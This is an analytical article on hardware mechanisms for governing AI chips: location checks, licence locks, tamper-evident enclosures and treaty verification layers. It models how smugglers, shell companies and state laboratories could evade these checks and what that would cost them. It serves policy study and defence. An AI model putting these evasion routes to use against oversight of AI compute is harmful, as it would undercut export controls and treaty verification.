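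| Buys from a maker outside the scheme | Nothing on those chips | Nothing on those chips |
| Has a state's laboratories | Missing replies still show, but the state may be able to forge some | The lock adds to the cost of each chip, until the laboratory finds a method that works on all of them |

### The evader who needs a law-abiding seller

A smuggler who wants a regular supply of chips has to keep his seller's trust. For example, a hypothetical reseller might receive 1,000 chips a quarter and divert all of them, but his seller would stop supplying him as soon as anyone found out.

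chips diverted = 1,000 × number of quarters before discovery

| Time before discovery | Chips diverted | Chips he fails to get over two years |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Two quarters | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| One year | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Two years | 8,000 | 0 |

A buyer who never intends to comply loses his supply after one batch if the missing replies expose him within a quarter, and after eight if it takes two years. A reporting mechanism doesn't recover the chips he already has or stop them working. But it can keep up to 7,000 more out of his hands, because the seller does comply and can stop shipping when the replies go missing.

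A reseller whose shell company is exposed can quickly set up another, which costs almost nothing compared with the 1,000 chips it could order, worth up to $37.5 million. If he has a new company ready each quarter and it can immediately order 1,000 chips, he still gets 8,000 in two years, even if investigators expose every company within three months. Fast detection does almost nothing to stop him unless sellers also limit how much an unproven customer can buy.

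Suppose a new customer can have only 100 chips until those have replied from the declared site. Eight shell companies in succession would yield 800 chips instead of 8,000. The reseller could run several companies at once, but each would need an address, a plausible owner and a data centre that could pass the seller's checks. A patient reseller could also behave honestly with the first 100 chips and divert the next 1,000. He would then have to leave up to $3.75 million worth of hardware running at a real site, though he might earn rent from it. He couldn't present the same chips again for his next company, because the registry would already list them. This would slow him down and add perhaps a tenth to his costs, but it would not stop him.

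So the reply that evaders depend on compliant sellers still holds against the objection about shell companies, but in a weaker form. The mechanism distinguishes proven customers from unproven ones, and the purchase limit restricts how much the unproven ones can buy. Honest newcomers therefore have to wait a few months for their full order.

### What silence is worth to an investigator

Supporters also argue that a chip's silence is evidence. Burga explains that taking a chip offline produces no report of smuggling, but it does end the confirmations that the chip hasn't been smuggled. In the earlier example of 100,000 registered chips, a silent chip was about 20 times as likely to have been diverted as a chip picked at random.

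Someone still has to follow this up. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that the shell companies typically relabel the chips, ship them to China and then disappear, so an investigator who arrives three months later may find an empty office. The Bureau of Industry and Security can't afford many such visits. IAPS reported in July 2026 that the Bureau had a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million the administration had requested for the 2027 fiscal year would not fully make up for this. IAPS proposes giving more of the work to exporters and independent auditors, but the Bureau has no system for accrediting auditors.

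This objection is serious if the aim is to recover the chips or prosecute the smuggler, but less so if the aim is to stop the next shipment, because a seller can see that 1,000 chips have failed to reply without knowing where they went. The Bureau could require sellers to withhold further shipments automatically when this happens, and keep its few investigators for customers who dispute the result.

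### When silence has a price

With a reporting mechanism, the evader loses future chips but keeps full use of the ones he has. An enforcing mechanism also restricts the chips he already has. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if a chip slows down or stops without continuing approval, a diverted chip isn't useful, so there is less reason to divert it.

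How much less depends on what buyers think of the lock. Take a chip that would be worth $37,500 to a buyer who expected to use it for five years. Its licence lasts 18 days, and the buyer believes there is a probability q that he can defeat the lock. Ignoring the small value of those 18 days, the chip is now worth:

q × $37,500

At a one in four chance, this is about $9,400, and a smuggler who paid full price would lose heavily. At a nine in ten chance, it is about $33,800, and the smuggler could still sell to anyone whom export controls had left short of chips. One well-publicised break could therefore remove most of the deterrent very quickly, even for chips that nobody had yet unlocked.

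An actor cannot defeat a lock of this kind by staying silent, but may be able to by lying. A front company that still looks respectable can keep applying for licences and pass them on. The regulator therefore needs another way to learn which applications to refuse, and Aarne and Petrie suggest disabling chips that are found not to be at their registered location. A location check makes the front company's task much harder, because it would have to produce replies from the declared site as well as paperwork.

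No smuggler faces a hardware-enforced licensing lock today. The Chip Security Act does not require one, and Ansari says the mechanism still needs research and development. For on-chip metering, a related mechanism, he cites an estimate of up to four years for development and another four for deployment. If locks took as long, an evader who stockpiled chips now could use them for most of their useful lives before locks became common.

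### Withdrawing support

When a customer's chips stop replying, the maker can also punish the customer without touching the chips. It can refuse repairs, replacements, new software and further sales. Large clusters need a steady supply of spare parts, so this threat has some force. The maker needs no new hardware, only a record of the serial numbers of chips that have stopped replying, which it can check against repair requests.

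The damage builds up slowly, however. If 5 per cent of an evader's chips failed each year and he could replace none of them, a cluster of 10,000 would still have about 8,600 working chips after three years. Old software would keep running after its maker withdrew support, and independent repairers could fix some of the failures. The Chinese institute that C4ADS found buying A100s from an unauthorised distributor was evidently willing to do without the usual relationship with Nvidia. Losing support would do the most harm to a business that buys every new generation of chips and has valuable customers to satisfy. Such a business is closer to an opportunist than to a committed evader.

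### The evader with another supplier

The original argument is correct about someone who buys chips from a maker outside the scheme, because no ping or licence can affect a chip that wasn't designed to respond to one. Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing technical would prevent a country with its own chip industry from leaving the mechanism out.

Governments would have to act on the factories instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that chips that work only while their users comply with agreed rules could soon make data centres outside the rules useless. But officials would first have to find the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, probably through satellite images and other methods that do not involve the chips. Ansari says governments can already watch for new factories and restrict the machines that factories need, but he warns that the industry may not stay concentrated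 in so few companies until the mechanisms are developed.

The checks could even help the outside maker, if buyers who dislike American tracking turn to it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while lenient ones let evasion persist. A location check seems unlikely to make much difference here, since the ban on selling the best chips to China already gives Chinese firms a far stronger reason to develop their own.

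A second supplier also offers only a limited escape, because its chips are scarce. Transformer described huge demand in China and limited capacity to manufacture chips there, and quoted the historian Chris Miller's judgement that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. The smuggling is good evidence of this, since few people would pay smugglers for something they could easily buy at home. An evader who loses his Nvidia supply may well obtain Chinese chips, but then some other Chinese user goes without them. As long as Chinese factories can't meet demand, each chip that checks keep out of China leaves the country with less total computing power, even if the evader is barely affected.

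### The evader with a laboratory

Ansari sorts attackers by what they can realistically do to a chip in their possession. Commercial cheats mostly look for mistakes in firmware or in the logic that checks a licence, and makers can fix many of these with known techniques. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States with specialised laboratories could alter the circuits of individual chips, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible.

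A simple calculation shows why the number of chips matters. Let p be the price of a chip, c the cost of attacking it, and s the share of chips that the attack destroys. Each working, unlocked chip then costs:

(p + c) / (1 − s)

If a chip costs $37,500, each attack costs $10,000 and one attack in five ruins the chip, each working unlocked chip costs about $59,400, or 58 per cent above the normal price. For 10,000 working chips, the extra cost is nearly $220 million. A reseller couldn't compete at that price, but a large state might well pay it. The attack figures are assumptions, since nobody has published what it would cost to unlock AI chips in bulk.

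The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* are meant to raise c and s, because an attacker would have to defeat every one without damaging the chip. In computer security, by contrast, an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Ansari doubts that the blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, have room for the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary.

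The formula also assumes that the laboratory must repeat its work for each chip. A flaw in the firmware or shared design could let it unlock every chip of a given model for almost nothing, and the state could pass the method on to smugglers who had no laboratory. Ansari worries more that a state could secretly plant such a weakness during design or manufacture, so that a whole production run has it.

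Forging location replies is also easiest for a state. Burga thinks perhaps only openly hostile, state-backed actors could forge them for thousands of GPUs with precise timing. Even they would find it slow and expensive, and a failed attempt could expose them. If the mechanism locks chips that lack a valid licence, a laboratory that obtained a chip's key would still have to defeat the lock, because the regulator holds the key that signs licences.

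The number of chips a state must compromise depends on what it wants to do. Aarne and Petrie point out that a large forbidden training run requires many compromised chips, whereas adapting or running a model can begin with a few. Stealing a powerful model from protected hardware may take only one. Tamper resistance that makes 10,000 chips too expensive to unlock may therefore do nothing to stop a state from stealing a model.

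Ansari accepts that a state can break some chips and proposes making sure that the attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. This works only if the state admits inspectors. Whether rival states would do so depends on treaties, but a state that never intended to comply would presumably keep them out. That supports Burga's refusal to rely on the mechanisms for sales to China or Russia.

### What visible compliance is worth

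Making honest owners visible has some value, although Hoefer treats it as a burden with no return. Investigators can set aside every chip that replies from the right place, and those replies may also help the chip's owner to buy more. If better checks lead to narrower export rules, CNAS (2024) expects foreign buyers to be less likely to turn to suppliers outside the United States. According to AI Frontiers, location checks could also make it easier to sell chips to countries that stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

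Burga offers a precedent from data encryption. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted data from its normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. All the large American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise that they do. The rules on military exports later gained a similar exemption. The precedent shows that companies will adopt a security feature in return for easier rules, but customers want encryption anyway because it protects their own secrets. A location check mainly reassures a foreign government, so the easier rules would have to provide most of the incentive.

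They may not be enough everywhere. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that a badly calibrated Chip Security Act could erode the trust that supports America's position in the chip market. Honest owners also have to deal with false alarms. In the example of 100,000 chips, more legitimately held chips than diverted ones failed to respond, and their owners would all have had to explain why. A sensible regulator would start with a telephone call, but a small company may still need a lawyer to help it respond.

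False confidence in these checks could do more harm than the paperwork they require. Ansari fears that policies which ignore determined adversaries may create a false sense of security and delay the development of better protection. A government that trusted the checks could also allow more chip exports and end up supplying smugglers.

Suppose Burga's two import limits apply to 100 companies in less trusted countries, two of which are fronts for smugglers. If each company can import 200 chips a year without a licence, the fronts divert 400 a year. If the limit rises to 1,700 for chips with a location check, the honest companies can import up to 147,000 more chips a year in total. But if each front orders its whole allowance at once, the fronts divert 3,400 chips before anyone notices a missing reply. If sellers instead deliver the allowance in quarterly instalments and stop when a batch doesn't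 reply to the location check, the fronts get 850. That is still more than twice as many as under the stricter limit, but they can do this only once unless they set up new companies.

Burga's proposal avoided this risk because the rules then already allowed 1,700 chips, and he wanted to lower that limit for chips without the security features. If the features failed, smugglers could get no more chips than before. The risk is greater for a government that starts with strict limits and relaxes them, as the Chip Security Act invites the Commerce Department to consider. The department could limit the damage by raising a customer's allowance only after the chips from earlier orders have replied from the right place for some time.

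## Would they work between rival states?

A government enforcing export controls checks on smugglers and their customers, but governments in a treaty to limit AI development would check on each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without the other's approval. Each would want to prove that it was keeping the agreement and to find out whether the other was. A government that chose to cheat would control the data centre and its staff, and would have laboratories that could take the chips apart. It could train the forbidden model without moving any chips, and a ping would still correctly place them in their declared building.

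*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts, divides the inspectors' job into four questions:

1. Did the state do the computing that it declared?
2. Did that computing follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do a large job that the state left out?
4. Does the state have many chips that it never declared?

Good evidence on three of the four questions is worth little if inspectors can't answer the fourth, because a cheat will look for the question they are worst at answering. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so someone running a stolen model on a few machines could escape most of the checks it describes.

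### Six layers of checks

The paper proposes six largely independent approaches, which it calls layers. Only the first uses functions built into the AI chips.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the chip | Sign a record of the models, code and data that the chip used | The inspecting state may not trust whoever designed or made the chip |
| Network taps | Copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
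| Analogue sensors | Measure power use and other physical signs, and compare them with what the declared work should need | A small violation can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately to the other side | A cheat may use only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other state's help | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

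Functions in the chip could eventually give the most precise evidence, because the other layers infer the chip's work from outside. They are also the hardest to secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. If a serious flaw turned up in the hardware of 4 million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because technicians can add them to existing machines and both states can examine them first, but precise measurements might require one device for every chip.

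Each layer is meant to answer all four questions by itself, so that it can catch what the others miss. If each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time (0.6⁶). In practice, their failures will be less independent than this. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and perhaps the spies as well. If the six layers protected only as well as two independent ones, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 36 per cent. The layers can also protect one another, since a state that tampers with its chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

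The layers that depend on people need little preparation. The technical layers can probably be evaded until much more research is done, and little has been spent on it so far. One leading design received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and hardware mechanisms generally were expected to receive $2 million to $10 million in 2025. In one early trial, the UK AI Security Institute used existing confidential computing to run private safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. The trial provided useful experience, but none of the partners was a hostile state trying to fake the result.

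Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, despite making four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power needed, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years.

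Their plan needs special-purpose checking hardware in the data centres and at least one data centre, verified by both sides, where inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work without taking a model or its data home. The five years therefore depend on rival governments paying for the equipment and letting it into their buildings, which could be harder than the engineering.

### Locating chips when a state may cheat

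*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two ways to track a rival's chips. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This is technically possible now, though millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has a central record of them. Alternatively, the chips could report their own locations. The paper estimates that secure functions for this are at least two years away, mainly because a state might extract a chip's secret key, and that existing chips are probably too insecure to rely on against the most capable states.

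The paper requires any mechanism, including firmware licences, to withstand an attack by one of the world's most advanced states, which holds the chips and may spend billions of dollars on getting round the checks. Such a state could afford to develop the physical attacks to which Petrie's design is vulnerable, and would have years to use them. A firmware licence alone would therefore give a rival very little assurance.

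Inspectors could add tamper evidence, so that any attack leaves the traces Ansari wants them to find. Reuel and colleagues distinguish this from tamper response, in which the hardware reacts automatically, for example by erasing its secrets or destroying itself. A seal on a server provides tamper evidence. A technician can still open the server, but to avoid detection he has to replace the seal convincingly before the next inspection and stay out of the camera's view.

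Cameras would have to show the machines without revealing what they were computing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips should record when they are switched on and off, so that inspectors can ask about any time a chip was off long enough for someone to tamper with it. A licence protected in this way is much more useful, because breaking it in secret requires deceiving the inspectors as well as getting past the chip's protections. But tamper evidence needs regular inspections, and a government willing to be caught can break the seals.

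### A sealed processor that both sides can inspect

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want the hardware itself to act as the trusted third party that rival states lack. Their design, known as FlexHEG, seals an AI chip and all its memory in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, the monitoring chip mentioned earlier. It would work like this:

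1. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can also observe some of what the AI chip is doing.

2. The guarantee processor checks the work against a claim, such as a limit on training operations, and signs the result.

3. Guarantee processors in different enclosures confirm one another's identity and combine their results. A whole cluster could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number, the model or the data.

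4. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. It can also ruin the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

The tamper circuit is separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely through the guarantee processor. States could use the system only to check claims, or to enforce rules by having it refuse to run certain work. The design and code would be public so that experts from both sides could look for hidden functions.

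Public designs don't prove that a factory followed them. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for thorough testing. If n devices have been altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of sampling at least one altered device is 0.1 per cent if there is only one, 63 per cent if there are 1,000, and almost 100 per cent if there are 10,000. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a plan to corrupt enough chips for a huge training run, provided that the tests recognise an altered device. It would be nearly useless against a state that needed only one altered device to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a state that had corrupted a batch couldn't count on receiving it.

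*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to check chips from design to production and found that no single technique was enough. It recommends that neutral organisations carry out several overlapping checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

The enclosure is also difficult to engineer. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper methods on the powerful chips used for AI, which produce far more heat than ordinary ones. The enclosure must let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds requirements for the guarantee processor, including a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and, ideally, signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. If the owner could set the clock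 back, an expired permission could look current.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a simple version, which only proves a chip's location, would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect the full system to take several years. Until then, they suggest using a modified network card to guard a whole server, with locks, seals, sensors and cameras around it. This would probably be worth having if inspectors visited often, but it would be much less secure than an enclosure that could withstand attack by a state's laboratory while unattended.

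Even a perfect guarantee processor could monitor only the computation, not what people did with the result. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

These mechanisms would not reveal a secret data centre full of ordinary chips, because those chips would send no reports and have no seals to break. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors might reliably detect hidden sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that smaller ones would be too easy to disguise. From a distance, AI chips look much like other computers, and the world has tens of thousands of data centres.

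That threshold is uncomfortably high. At the speed assumed earlier, 16,384 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 177 days. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 11 megawatts, compared with 35 megawatts for 50,000 chips, excluding cooling and other equipment. A state could also divide the work among four sites of 5,000 chips. If distance reduces efficiency only slightly, as Harack and colleagues assume, those sites could finish in about 145 days, and each would be only a tenth of the size that inspectors might expect.

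Records from the few factories that make advanced AI chips offer a better starting point, but a 1 per cent error could still hide 10,000 chips in the earlier example, enough to complete the same run in about 290 days.

Infrared satellite images and electricity records can point to unexplained heat or power use, but neither proves that a building contains AI chips. A state could hide the chips underground or underwater, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so hiring one would create new witnesses.

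A large AI project has many possible witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them in core roles, without counting staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each person who knew about a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent with 287 people, 57 per cent with 85 and 18 per cent with 20.

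However, a government could staff a secret project with its most loyal people, watch them closely and threaten their families. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. A treaty could help potential whistleblowers by guaranteeing staff regular in-person meetings with the other side's inspectors and rewarding reports. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

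### Countries outside the agreement

A country outside the agreement could train the forbidden model itself or rent its chips to a member that wanted to cheat. Members could use export controls to keep most AI chips in countries that accept inspections, which would also leave fewer governments to persuade to join. Aarne and Petrie observe that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. While that remains true, members could make it hard for an outsider to build up a large stock of these chips.

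A member with its own factories could still leave the agreement by making chips without the guarantee processor. But this would take time, and the other members might notice before that member had made enough chips to matter.

### Who would hold the keys?

If chips enforce the treaty's rules, somebody has to sign changes to those rules. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states or blocs would each hold a key, and all of them would have to sign any change. Each update would expire after a limited time, perhaps three months, and chips would then need a new one. To prevent one state from stopping everybody's chips by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the existing rules, but changing them would still require every signature.

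Unanimity prevents one government from rewriting the rules for its own benefit, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Worse, a state might secretly find a flaw that unlocked its own chips and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving its rivals bound by rules it could ignore. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that enforces it. If one side were caught cheating, the other could respond at once, without having to unlock its own chips first.

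Verification alone doesn't resolve the problem of chips that a government says it has lost but may be keeping in a secret data centre. If those chips needed licences, refusing to renew the licences would reassure the other side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which a state's own machines issue the licences while the rival monitors all communication with those machines. The rival would know how many licences the state had issued but couldn't withhold any. This seems easier for a government to accept than a foreign veto, though the state would need well-protected spare machines in case somebody sabotaged the first ones.

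A state has good reasons to refuse chips that a rival can query or disable. Its armed forces may come to depend on them. An inventory of its data centres could give an enemy a list of targets in a war, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The state may also suspect that the chips have hidden functions, as Chinese regulators already do with Nvidia's chips. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and warn that physical defences are even harder to check for deliberate flaws than cryptography.

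They suggest that rivals could design the hardware together or that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. In the second arrangement, everything would pass through both processors and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side could forge a result alone. But a hidden fault in one processor could make the outputs differ and lock the chip, so the arrangement protects a state better against false evidence than against sabotage. Two processors would also cost more, perhaps raising the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

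Governments would accept these risks only if they thought the agreement would hold. Aarne and Petrie tested this with a simple model of two rivals, each of which could keep the agreement or break it and race for dominance. Suppose the existing balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth v, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If w is the cheat's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, and r is the risk of catastrophe, then in this simplified version cheating pays when:

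(1 − r) × w × v > 1

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement could hold with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a 75 per cent chance of winning and a prize worth 1.5 times the existing balance. Those figures give 1.01 in the simplified formula, close enough to break-even that small changes in them could alter the conclusion. If a government thought winning was worth twice the existing balance, it would keep the agreement only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than 33 per cent. If faster detection cut its chance of winning to 60 per cent, a risk of 17 per cent would be enough for the same prize.
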